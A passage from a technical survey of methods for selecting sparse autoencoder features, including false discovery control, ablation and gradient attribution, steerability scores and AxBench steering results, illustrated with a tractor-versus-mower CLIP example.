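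Another option is to require stronger evidence for each feature. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, we can divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 16,384, or about 0.000003. This is often too strict, especially when many features are correlated and the tests partly repeat one another. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) uses a method that accounts for these correlations. It shuffles the labels many times, recomputes every neuron's score after each shuffle, and records the highest. A neuron passes only if its real score is higher than nearly all of these maxima. Shuffling breaks any link with the labels but leaves the correlations between neurons intact. In a model for tabular data, applied to hospital records, fewer than 1% of the neurons passed tests for both the strength and the specificity of their link to a medical concept.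 The method would work the same way for SAE features.

Someone who wants a list of candidates may accept false positives if they make up a small share of it. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the selected features. The standard way to keep it below a level $q$ is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ features by their p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme if the feature were irrelevant), finds the largest rank $r$ at which the p-value is at most $qr/m$, and selects the first $r$ features. With $q = 0.1$ and 16,384 features, a list of 200 features needs p-values of at most 0.0012. About 20 irrelevant features would get p-values that low, which is 10% of the list. But the procedure tests each feature separately, so the general gull feature and the grey back feature would both pass.

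### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate for features that we select jointly. For every real feature, we generate an artificial copy, its knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but we generate them without looking at the labels. We then fit one L1-penalised regression to all real features and knockoffs together, and compute for each feature

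$$W_i = |\beta_i| - |\tilde\beta_i|$$

where $\tilde\beta_i$ is the weight of the knockoff. A relevant feature should beat its knockoff and have a large positive $W_i$. For an irrelevant one, the original and the knockoff are interchangeable, so $W_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with $W_i \le -t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have $W_i \ge t$. We choose the smallest threshold $t$ for which

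$$\frac{1 + \#\{i: W_i \le -t\}}{\#\{i: W_i \ge t\}} \le q$$

and select all features with $W_i \ge t$.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to find features that distinguish positive from negative film reviews. Enkhbayar kept the 512 of 32,768 features with the highest average activation and computed knockoffs on 4,096 sentences. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 features, which implies that at most 11 features had a $W_i$ at or below the negative of the selection threshold. The feature with the third-highest $W_i$ fired on only 5% of the sentences, so features that rarely fire can still matter.

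Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information about the task beyond what all the others provide, which Kohavi and John call strong relevance. A feature can fail this test because there is too little data or because other features carry the same information. Two perfect duplicates would both count as irrelevant, even if they were the best features in the SAE. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the highly active features carry information about the task and three quarters do not, but the claim about the three quarters does not follow from their failure to be selected.

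Near-duplicates also weaken the test for other features. In the version Enkhbayar uses, a single setting limits how far every knockoff may differ from its original, and one pair of near-duplicates can force that setting close to zero. Every knockoff is then almost a copy of its original, so even relevant features can hardly score higher than their knockoffs. Merging near-duplicates beforehand would avoid both problems.

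The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 13 of these 129 features could be false. It also depends on the knockoffs reproducing the distribution of the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, while SAE features are zero on most inputs and positive on the rest. The shortlist by activation also excluded over 98% of the features before the test. Enkhbayar reports a classification accuracy of 77.4%, but measured it on the same sentences used to select the features. Accuracy on new sentences would be a better test of the selected features.

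All these methods protect against chance associations, but not against real ones that the classifier ignores. With 100 images of each class, red paint would pass a held-out test and every correction for multiple tests.

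## The effect of a single feature on the output

A feature can correlate with a class without affecting the classifier's decision, as the red paint feature does. The grass feature affects the decision even though it barely correlates with either class. Measuring a feature's effect on the decision therefore requires the classifier as well as the labels.

### Ablation and attribution

Ablating a feature means fixing it at a chosen value and running the rest of the network. Zero-ablation sets the feature to zero. Subtracting $c_i d_i$ from the original activation does this while keeping the SAE's reconstruction error. Mean-ablation sets the feature to its average $\bar{c}_i$ over some reference images. In both cases, the effect is the margin after ablation minus the margin before.

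Attribution estimates the same effect without a separate run for each feature. It multiplies the change in the feature by the gradient of the margin $M$:

$$A_i = (c_i' - c_i)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial c_i}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the margin changes when $c_i$ changes slightly from its current value. A single backward pass, the computation also used to train networks, gives the gradients for all features. Zero-ablation changes $c_i$ by $-c_i$, so the estimated change in the margin is $-c_i$ times the gradient. Many researchers leave out the minus sign and report activation times gradient as the feature's contribution.

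The gradient in the linear formula is $g_i$ everywhere, so attribution exactly equals the effect of ablation. The table shows the results for image A, which starts with a margin of −0.1. The averages for mean-ablation come from all 200 tractor and mower images.

| Feature | Difference in mean activation | Effect of zero-ablation | Effect of mean-ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | −0.30 | +0.60 | +0.05 |
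| Red paint | +1.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Large rear wheel | +1.60 | −0.60 | −0.33 |
| Cab | +0.39 | −0.40 | −0.32 |

The red paint feature has the strongest association but no effect on the output. The grass feature has the weakest association, but zeroing it raises the margin to +0.5 and corrects the answer.

The two kinds of ablation give different results for grass because zero-ablation measures everything the feature contributes, including what it contributes to nearly every other image, while mean-ablation measures only the effect of its difference from the average. That difference is small here, since the activation is 6 and the average is 5.55. Mean-ablation also changes inactive features. On a tractor without a cab, it raises the cab feature from 0 to about 0.2 and the margin by 0.08, while zero-ablation has no effect.

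*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) gives a reason to accept zero as the reference value for SAE features, though not for neurons. A feature is nonzero only when some part of the activation differs from its average. This holds well for the cab feature but badly for the grass feature, which fires on 185 of the 200 images.

### When a gradient misjudges a large change

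A gradient describes the output only near the present activation, while ablation may move a feature a long way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

Suppose the output is $\min(x, 1)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as the feature's activation $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the attribution for setting $x$ to zero is also zero, even though the output would fall from 1 to 0. The feature would look irrelevant because its activation is already past the point where the output stops rising.

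A gradient can also overestimate an effect. At $x = 2$, the function $x^2/4$ has the value 1 and a gradient of 1. Setting $x$ to zero is a change of −2, so attribution predicts that the output will fall by 2, but it falls by only 1.

Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along the straight path from the old values to the new ones:

$$IG_i = (c_i' - c_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial c_i}\big(c + s\,(c' - c)\big)\,ds$$

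The first function's gradient is 0 on half of the path and 1 on the other half, so it averages ½. Multiplying this by the change of −2 gives the correct effect of −1. Averaging also gives the right answer for the second function, whose gradient averages ½ along the path too.

In practice, one evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. If only one feature moves along the path, this takes more computation than ablating it. The method saves computation when all features move together, because the same gradients then serve every feature. The results add up to the total effect of changing all the features, but each feature's result is a share of that total and may differ from the effect of ablating that feature alone.

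*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared the estimated and true effects of SAE features in Pythia-70M. Plain gradient estimates were accurate except in the earliest layers, where they were too low. Integrated gradients with ten steps gave much better estimates in those layers.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows how to detect doubtful estimates in advance. The largest part of the error is usually $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the gradient estimate gives a reliability score. The estimate is sound when the score is near 0, but at 1 the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the term to the estimate corrects it. For $x^2/4$ the term is +1, which turns the prediction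 of −2 into the true −1. The calculation takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass, so Zhang and Wang apply it only to components with a poor score. They tested it mainly on attention heads and neurons, not SAE features. It also fails on the flat function, where both the gradient and the second derivative are zero at $x = 2$. Only a method that takes several steps along the path can detect the slope further down.

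### What observed data leave open

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that in general no number of observed activations and outputs is enough to reveal a feature's effect without ablations or gradients.

Suppose that the "large rear wheel" and "tractor tyre" features have the same activation in every photograph, and that the margin rises by 0.6 whenever both rise by 1. The wheel feature might contribute 0.6 and the tyre feature nothing, or the other way round, or the wheel feature might contribute 5 and the tyre feature −4.4. All of these fit the data equally well, because neither feature ever changes without the other. Steering the wheel feature alone could therefore change the margin by any amount, in either direction.

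The proof generalises this example. Given any function that fits the observations, we can add a term that is zero at every observed activation but slopes along a direction in which the observed activations never differ. The new function fits just as well but gives a different effect for any change along that direction. Correlations, differences in means, probe weights and all other scores that use only observed activations and outputs therefore cannot determine the effect. With access to the model, we can compute the slope directly.

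Guo and colleagues also measured how much of a typical steering change lies in unexplored directions, and found a median of over 99.9% in their evaluation data. The small size of their prompt groups helps explain this high figure. They compared prompts only within groups that share a task, an answer and a length, and no group had more than eleven prompts. The differences among eleven activations span at most ten dimensions, out of hundreds or thousands.

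A large image dataset would leave far fewer directions in activation space unexplored. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, easily enough for CLIP's class token to vary in all 768 of its dimensions. If the readout is linear, regressing the output on the whole activation would then recover the effect of every direction. But most selection methods score features one at a time, and those scores can be wrong no matter how many images there are.

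### Why a probe's prediction differs from the effect

To compare association with effect on the same scale, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe that predicts the model's output from a feature, then multiply the probe's slope by the planned change in the feature. This gives the change in output that the association predicts. They prove that the difference between this prediction and the attribution is exactly the sum of three terms.

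The Stein residual comes from curvature. Suppose the output is $x^3$ and $x$ is always −1 or 1 in the data. The line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the gradient at both points is 3.

The omitted-variable term comes from other things that vary along with the feature. Red paint shows how large it can be. If the four features fire independently within each class, a probe that predicts the margin from red paint alone has a slope of 0.13. Tractors have more red paint, and they also have wheels and cabs, which do raise the margin. The probe therefore predicts that removing the red paint from image A would lower the margin by

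$$3 \times 0.13 \approx 0.4$$

This equals the real effect of removing the cab, but removing red paint actually has no effect. For grass, which varies mostly within the classes, the same kind of probe has a slope of −0.12, close to the true −0.1.

The edit-gradient covariance arises when the size of the change and the model's sensitivity vary together. Suppose the output is $x^2/4$, and $x$ is 0 for half of the inputs and 2 for the other half. Zero-ablation changes $x$ by 0 in the first half, where the gradient is 0, and by −2 in the second, where the gradient is 1, so the average attribution is −1. The average change is −1 and the average gradient is ½, so their product is −½. The covariance is the difference between the average attribution and this product, which is also −½. It is always zero for steering by a fixed amount. It can be large for features that rarely fire, since ablation changes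 them a lot on a few inputs and not at all on the rest.

In this last example the probe also predicts −½, which is the true average effect of ablation, while the attribution is off by a factor of two. The theorem explains why the two predictions differ, but we need real ablations to tell which is better.

### Predictions against real ablations

Guo and colleagues ablated features this way in four language models (GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), using one SAE for each. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital or language, giving antonyms, adding two numbers and working out which of two people received an object. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations within each task. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to evaluate them.

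Guo and colleagues chose candidate features using FDFI, a method that scores each feature's importance for predicting the output while accounting for correlations between features. They zeroed these features one at a time and compared the actual effects with both predictions.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
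| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

These percentages exclude ablations that had no effect. Gradients predicted the sign of the remaining effects in 91% to 97% of cases and had a smaller average error on every model. They predicted the size of effects less well on the Gemma models, where the correlation between predicted and real effects was about 0.6, compared with over 0.9 on the other two models.

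The probe's sign agreement of 17% to 35% is below the 50% expected from guessing, mostly because of how Guo and colleagues set up the comparison. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change when a feature fires only on earlier tokens, and a prediction of zero counts as a wrong sign. Guo and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to averages over all tokens. These probes predicted no change for at most 2% of the features, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16% to 54% of the features and were typically several times too large.

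The problem also appears when the probe reads the right token. Guo and colleagues chose the features with the largest probe slopes and steered the last token by very small amounts. The typical slope was 130 to 400 times the measured effect, while the gradient-based attribution matched it almost perfectly. That match mainly confirms that the gradients are correct, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step.

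The feature ranked most important for a task can affect the output less than a lower-ranked one. Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that FDFI ranks first for this task raises the probability only to 0.353, while zeroing the one ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. Zeroing the first feature changes the activations four times as much, but in a direction that hardly affects the answer. The gradient-based estimates of the two effects, 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations, were close to the measured values of 0.015 and 0.201. Both features slightly suppressed the right answer, which their importance scores do not show. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the main analysis, using a rule that required gradient-based selection to have done better, so it shows that such cases exist but not that they are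 common.

### Selecting features by their effect

Better predictions help with selection only if they change which features are chosen. Guo and colleagues tested this by using six methods to choose sets of up to ten features, zeroing each set on new prompts and measuring the average change in the output. The table compares the sets chosen by attribution with those chosen by the other five methods across 28 model-task combinations.

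| Other method | Average extra effect of the attribution-based set | Combinations where it had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probe slope | 1.06 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.72 | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | 23 of 28 |

VS2++ weights features by the difference in their mean activation between two groups, though here the groups were prompts with high and low probabilities of the right answer. This score did better against attribution than the probe slopes did. Attribution's average advantage over it came mostly from Gemma 2 9B, and there was none on Gemma 2 2B. Attribution's advantage over FDFI was not statistically clear. Attribution is therefore safer for finding features with large effects, but a simple contrast between groups sometimes finds features that are just as influential.

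Shu and colleagues based their selection method, Gradient SAE, on the gradient ranking they tested on reading-comprehension questions. The method keeps only features with a positive score. About 103 features are active in a typical prompt, and only 18% of the top half by activation are also in the top half by gradient score. In Gemma 2 9B Instruct, zeroing the top half by activation left 53% of the answers correct at layer 9 and 70% at layer 31. Zeroing the top half by gradient score left 31% and 7% correct, so the gap between the two rankings was much wider at layer 31. Gradient SAE also worked better than selecting by activation on Llama 3 8B.

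In a second experiment, Shu and colleagues used pairs of questions about the same passage. They removed the top features for one question, inserted the top features from the other, and checked whether the model answered the other question instead. With ten features, it did so in 8.0% of cases when features were ranked by gradient and 4.6% when they were ranked by activation. Low-ranked features never had this effect. Both rates are low, but the gradient ranking may have done better because activation mostly reflected the shared passage. The top half of features overlapped by 90% between the two questions when ranked by activation, but only 50% when ranked by gradient. Activation would similarly reflect the field in photographs of a tractor and a mower.

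Keeping only features with positive scores makes it harder to correct mistakes. When the output of interest is "tractor", the grass feature has a negative score on image A. Gradient SAE would therefore discard it, even though suppressing it is one of the easiest ways to correct the answer.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to classification, in which Gemma 2 9B Instruct labels statements "True" or "False" after being told to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE features in two ways: by how closely their decoder directions align with a probe for truth, and by the average size of the gradient of the True/False margin. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Zeroing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and zeroing 54 changed 27%. Zeroing 16 features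 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and zeroing random features changed 1%.

The gap was smaller on statements that were not used in the ranking, at 12.2% for features on both lists and 8.5% for features that ranked high only for the probe. Tiwari and colleagues also improved the selection by taking into account how active the probe's features were. The 16 features they selected this way changed 17.6% of the answers, and the method saves computation because it uses no gradients of the model's output. Much of the probe ranking's weakness may therefore come from including features that barely fire.

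Zeroing the features had a large effect on the model's answers but did not increase accuracy. Of the 90 answers that changed in a sample of 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False". Zeroing them pushed the model towards "False" whether or not that was correct.

### Features that compensate for one another

Measuring one feature at a time can miss features that are important together. Suppose two duplicate features each have an activation of 1, and a later layer applies the flat function $f$ from above to their sum, so the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Zeroing either feature lowers the sum to 1 but doesn't change the output, so both seem irrelevant, even though zeroing both reduces the output to 0. The gradient for each feature is also zero, because $f$ is flat at 2. If both features change together, integrated gradients assigns each of them half of the effect.

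Language models can compensate for a missing component in other ways. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer caused another to have a larger effect, which partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads across many kinds of text, although the compensation was incomplete and noisy. Ablation therefore tends to understate what a component does in the intact model, but it still correctly measures what happens when we remove the component and let the rest of the model respond.

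The amount of compensation may depend on how far an ablation moves a component, so an effect measured at one setting may not hold at another. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places zero-ablation, mean-ablation and other settings on a single scale of doses and measures effects along it.

For the same reason, the effects of single features do not always add up. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", Guo and colleagues zeroed two sets of ten features. The gradient predictions summed to +0.18 and +0.32, but the actual effects were −0.14 and −0.07. Two features from those sets had effects close to their predictions when zeroed individually. Testing a whole set together is therefore more reliable than adding up predictions for its features.

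Sets of units chosen by their effect on the output can still be small. Marks and colleagues explained most of Pythia-70M's performance at choosing between singular and plural verbs with fewer than 100 SAE units, but needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. This comparison favours the SAE because some of its units are whole reconstruction errors, each of which may contain many unknown features.

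### From language models to a class margin

Most of this evidence comes from language models, but the calculation is the same for CLIP, with the margin as the output. Dreyer and colleagues computed attributions for one class name at a time, so subtracting a feature's attribution for "lawn mower" from its attribution for "tractor" gives its attribution for the margin between the two.

The cosine similarity makes the readout slightly curved, because changing a feature also changes the length of $x$. If we ignore layer normalisation for a moment, the gradient of the difference between the two similarities is

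$$\frac{1}{\|x\|}\left(g_i - \frac{x \cdot d_i}{\|x\|^2}\; x \cdot (t_T - t_M)\right)$$

The second term corrects for the change in length. Dreyer and colleagues derive a similar term for a single class, where it can matter a lot. Here it is proportional to the margin, so it is near zero when CLIP scores the two classes almost equally. Those are the images for which a small change can correct the answer.

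Layer normalisation is also a minor problem. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by a positive number, rescales each entry by a fixed factor and adds a fixed bias. If the bias is negligible, as Dreyer and colleagues assume in their derivation, only the division is nonlinear, and dividing by a positive number cannot change which class scores highest. For an SAE on the final class token, we can therefore compute each feature's effect on the decision by passing its decoder direction through the linear steps and taking a dot product. This fits Dreyer and colleagues' finding that integrated gradients worked no better than plain gradients there. There are also no later attention layers to compensate for an ablated feature.

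Measuring the effect of a feature in an earlier layer requires gradients or actual ablations. If 64 features are active on an image, ablating each one separately takes 64 runs of the remaining layers, which is practical for a few images but slow for a whole dataset. Ranking all features by attribution and then ablating the top candidates is a sensible compromise. Both methods require access to the model's internal activations, and gradients also require its weights, so neither works for a model that returns only its outputs.

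One can select features for a pair of classes by averaging their attributions over many images. The average hides features that help on some images and harm on others, so the spread is also useful. For a single test image, the natural quantity to attribute is the margin between CLIP's two highest-scoring classes. The attributions then show which features support each class, but not which class is correct.

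## Features that respond to steering

Ablation and attribution measure what a feature contributes at its current strength, but correcting a mistake may require raising the feature far above that level or activating it on an image where it was inactive. A feature that reliably detects tractor wheels may still work poorly for steering CLIP toward the label "tractor", because an SAE uses one vector to detect a concept and another to add it to the model's activation.

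### Reading and writing

A feature fires according to its row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$, but steering adds its decoder direction $d_i$. The two vectors can differ for a good reason. Suppose a wheel adds $(1, 0)$ to a two-dimensional activation and bright light adds $(1, 1)$. To measure the wheel regardless of the light, the encoder needs the vector $(1, -1)$, whose dot product is 1 with the wheel's direction and 0 with the light's. But

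$$(1, -1) = 2\,(1, 0) - (1, 1)$$

so adding the encoder's vector to an activation would insert two wheels and remove one unit of light. To insert only a wheel, we have to add $(1, 0)$. For this reason, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the decoder directions, not the encoder's vectors, as the concepts that an SAE has learned.

Steering along the decoder direction may still not produce the expected output, because the output also depends on what follows the SAE. The red paint feature, for example, detects its concept perfectly but has a push of zero. In a deeper network, later layers can also turn one concept into another. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature that fires on words about cats but promotes words like "cute" and "lovely" when amplified. They used an LLM agent to describe what activates each feature of a language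 model and what the feature promotes. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable.

### A steerability score for CLIP

Joseph and colleagues measured how strongly individual features can change CLIP's output. They encoded a vocabulary of 5,000 words with CLIP's text encoder and converted each image's similarities to these words into probabilities. Then they set one feature to 150 at every position in the image, ran the remaining layers, and computed the probabilities again. With $N$ images, the steerability score of feature $f$ is

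$$S_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_n(v) - P_n(v)\big)^2$$

where $P_n(v)$ and $\tilde P_n(v)$ are the probabilities of word $v$ for image $n$ before and after steering.

Squaring makes the score higher when the change is concentrated on a few words. If the original probabilities are spread thinly and steering moves all the probability onto $m$ words in equal shares, the score is about $m \times (1/m)^2 = 1/m$. A score near 1 then means a single word gets nearly all of it. A score of 0.10 could mean ten words with 10% each, or one word with 32% and the rest spread over many others.

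In layer 11, the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features scored above 0.10. About 100 of them could move all the probability to one concept, such as "dragon". Other features had almost no effect or spread the probability over hundreds or thousands of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that these features may not matter for CLIP's output, may work only together with others, or may represent something the vocabulary has no word for.

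In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, steering features reached about 550 words (11% of the vocabulary) and steering neurons reached about 50 (1%). But the sample included only 192 of the layer's 768 neurons and about 64 times as many features. Joseph and colleagues found that similar shares of features and neurons could be steered, and that some neurons could be steered as strongly as the best features. The SAE's advantage is therefore that it offers many more units to steer, since the average feature is no easier to steer than the average neuron.

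### Concentrated change and the right class

A concentrated change may not be towards the right class. If the red paint feature moved all the probability to the word "red", it would score close to 1 but be useless for telling tractors from lawn mowers. The cab feature might spread the probability over "truck", "bus", "crane" and a dozen other vehicles and score below 0.10, even though it pushes towards tractor most strongly of the four features in the example.

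The score also depends on the vocabulary. Joseph and colleagues describe a feature that promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", among others. The words share a clear theme, but the probability was spread across them, which kept the score down. A feature that divided the probability equally between two unrelated words, "carrot" and "organization", would score about 0.5. To address this, Joseph and colleagues propose a second measure, the average distance of the promoted words from the centre of the vocabulary. But this measure doesn't compare the promoted words with one another, so two unrelated words that are both far from the centre would still get a high value.

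The strength of 150 is another reason for caution. Joseph and colleagues chose it because larger values made no further difference. We would expect this if only normalisation and a projection follow the SAE, because $x + s\,d_i$ becomes almost parallel to $d_i$ as the strength $s$ grows, and cosine similarity does not depend on length. CLIP then gives every image the label that best fits $d_i$. The score therefore reflects only the decoder direction, and a moderate increase in the feature may have a different effect on a particular photograph.

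For classification, a better score would use only the class names and keep the sign of the change. At the final layer, the push $g_i$ already does this and needs no steering runs. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed features to improve classification, they selected them by difference in mean activation, not by steerability.

An SAE is useful for steering only if it helps us decide which evidence in an image to strengthen. Strong steerability alone is not a reason to use one, because no feature can move the margin more efficiently than the difference between the class vectors. If $d_i$ has length one, the push $g_i$ is at most $\|t_T - t_M\|$, and it reaches this limit only if $d_i$ points along that difference.

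### Input and output features in language models

Researchers have studied the difference between detecting and producing a concept in more detail in language models. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores features separately on the two roles. Both scores use the 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that the feature's decoder direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output layer, a shortcut known as the logit lens. This resembles taking the dot product of a decoder direction with CLIP's class vectors.

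The input score measures whether the feature fires on the tokens in its list. Arad and colleagues take up to 100 texts that strongly activate the feature and find the token with the highest activation in each. The input score is the share of these tokens that appear in the list.

The output score measures whether steering makes the model produce them. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the activation of the prompt's most active feature. Among the 20 listed tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest as the next token. If $p$ is its probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the model's vocabulary, they compute

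$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. Since the listed tokens are usually improbable after a neutral prompt, a single steered run is enough to estimate the score.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few features scored high on both.

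For example, a layer-8 feature that fires on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no clear effect at low and medium strengths, and at high strength it made the model repeat the word "school". Steering apparently worked like inserting "primary" into the text for the model to continue. A layer-22 feature for hair has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

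Features with high values for both scores were not ideal either. They tended to make the model generate words that often appear with the word the feature detects. For example, a feature that fires on "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

CLIP doesn't predict the next word, so this error has no direct counterpart in image classification. The effect of depth is more likely to apply to CLIP, since features in its early layers also act mainly through later layers.

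A low output score could also mean that the list of tokens is wrong, since the logit lens is less reliable in early layers. Arad and colleagues reply that many early features have sensible lists, with high input scores even in the first two layers. That is a fair answer for those features, but not for the many middle-layer features with low input and output scores.

Filtering by output score made steering more successful. Without a filter, steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Among features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Part of this gain is expected because the output score and the test use the same list. Part also comes from layer depth, since using only features from later layers, without filtering by output score, raised the average to about 0.8.

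### How much filtering helps on AxBench

AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) is a more independent test. It gives a model an instruction and steers the model towards an unrelated concept. A language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three qualities: including the concept, fluency and following the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the final score zero. In the original study, SAEs did worse than simple baselines.

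Arad and colleagues repeated the test on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The table compares their results with those Wu and colleagues reported for SAEs and three other methods. ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from examples, LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and prompting means telling the model to include the concept.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
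| SAE, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but its size depends on the baseline. At layer 20, the filtered score is 2.9 times the score first reported and 1.9 times the score from their own unfiltered run. At layer 31, the ratios are 3.4 and 1.2. The unfiltered run is the better baseline because it differs only in the filter. Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher than those first reported because they sampled different instructions or because the AI judge was inconsistent. Steering strength may also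 have contributed, since they tuned it for each concept, while the original study, according to Jørgensen and Hansen, used one strength for all features.

The filtered averages also appear to cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter. Arad and colleagues do not report how many did, but their averages set an upper limit. Suppose a share $q$ of the concepts remained at layer 20. Scores can't be negative, so the remaining concepts cannot have a higher total than all the concepts together:

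$$0.546\,q \le 0.293, \qquad q \le 0.54$$

If the filtered rows use the same scores as the unfiltered run, the strictest filter removed at least 46% of the concepts at layer 20 and at least 18% at layer 31.

The filter finds the concepts for which the SAE has a working feature, but it doesn't find a better feature for the others. This is still useful because users can switch to another method for the concepts it rejects. But the comparison with LoRA and ReFT-r1 is uneven, since their averages include all the concepts. Scoring every method only on the concepts that pass the filter would be fairer.

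Liu, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting the AxBench score against coverage, the share of concepts kept. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the area under this curve was 30.5% larger with a filter based on their agent's descriptions than with the output score, and 23.2% larger than with no filter. The area with the output score was therefore about 6% smaller than with no filter. This suggests that much of the original gain came from dropping difficult concepts, though the result comes from one layer of a smaller model.

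### Selecting features with labelled examples

Jørgensen and Hansen instead started with features and looked for labels that fit them, which brought SAEs closer to the baselines. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, with users' tags as the labels. For each pair of feature and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fires predicts the tag. They dropped tags with few posts and features with a very low output score, and kept the 50 best pairs.

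On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features did about as well as LoRA did in the original AxBench study, though prompting was still better. The concepts differed from those in the original study because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags that best matched a feature. These tags seem easier in general, since prompting also scored higher on them. But the gap between SAEs and prompting in the concept rating nearly closed, so easier tags do not explain the whole improvement.

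Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so steering worked well for producing a topic even when features were chosen only by their association with its tag. This is surprising because association predicted effects poorly in other experiments. When Guo and colleagues chose the features with the largest probe slopes, the slope had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of them, depending on the model.

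The difference may arise because AxBench gives credit for any natural mention of the topic a feature detects, while Guo and colleagues measured the probability of one particular answer. Choosing between a tractor and a lawn mower is more like Guo and colleagues' task, because a feature for "farm machinery" could promote both classes.

Jørgensen and Hansen also preferred features that rarely fire on posts without the tag. Their main version of the F1 score treats each tag as if it applied to only one post in 1,000, so false alarms lower the score sharply. They report that this helped a lot, although the ordinary F1 score also worked well in a later run that excluded more of the rare tags. They could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it.

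### Sets of features and their neighbours

Most steering methods combine many features. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested whether the features with the highest association scores form the best set. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B on three tasks: making text more positive, making it less toxic, and controlling which of two conflicting sources of knowledge the model relies on. They ranked features by four scores, including differences in mean activation and firing frequency.

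Success rose quickly as features were added, then levelled off or fell. In another test, the top 50 features were kept and the next 50 were replaced with random ones from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets beat the original top 100. Together, these results suggest that rank is a poor guide beyond the first features, though the second result alone is weak evidence because the best of 32 random sets will often win by chance.

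Liu, Wang and Zou suspect that feature splitting is part of the reason, because some of the features that share a concept may score low but still steer well. Their method therefore goes down the ranking and, for each feature it selects, adds the features with the most similar decoder directions, giving less weight to less similar ones. This improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking, but the median gain was only 1.2 percentage points and the largest was 4.5.

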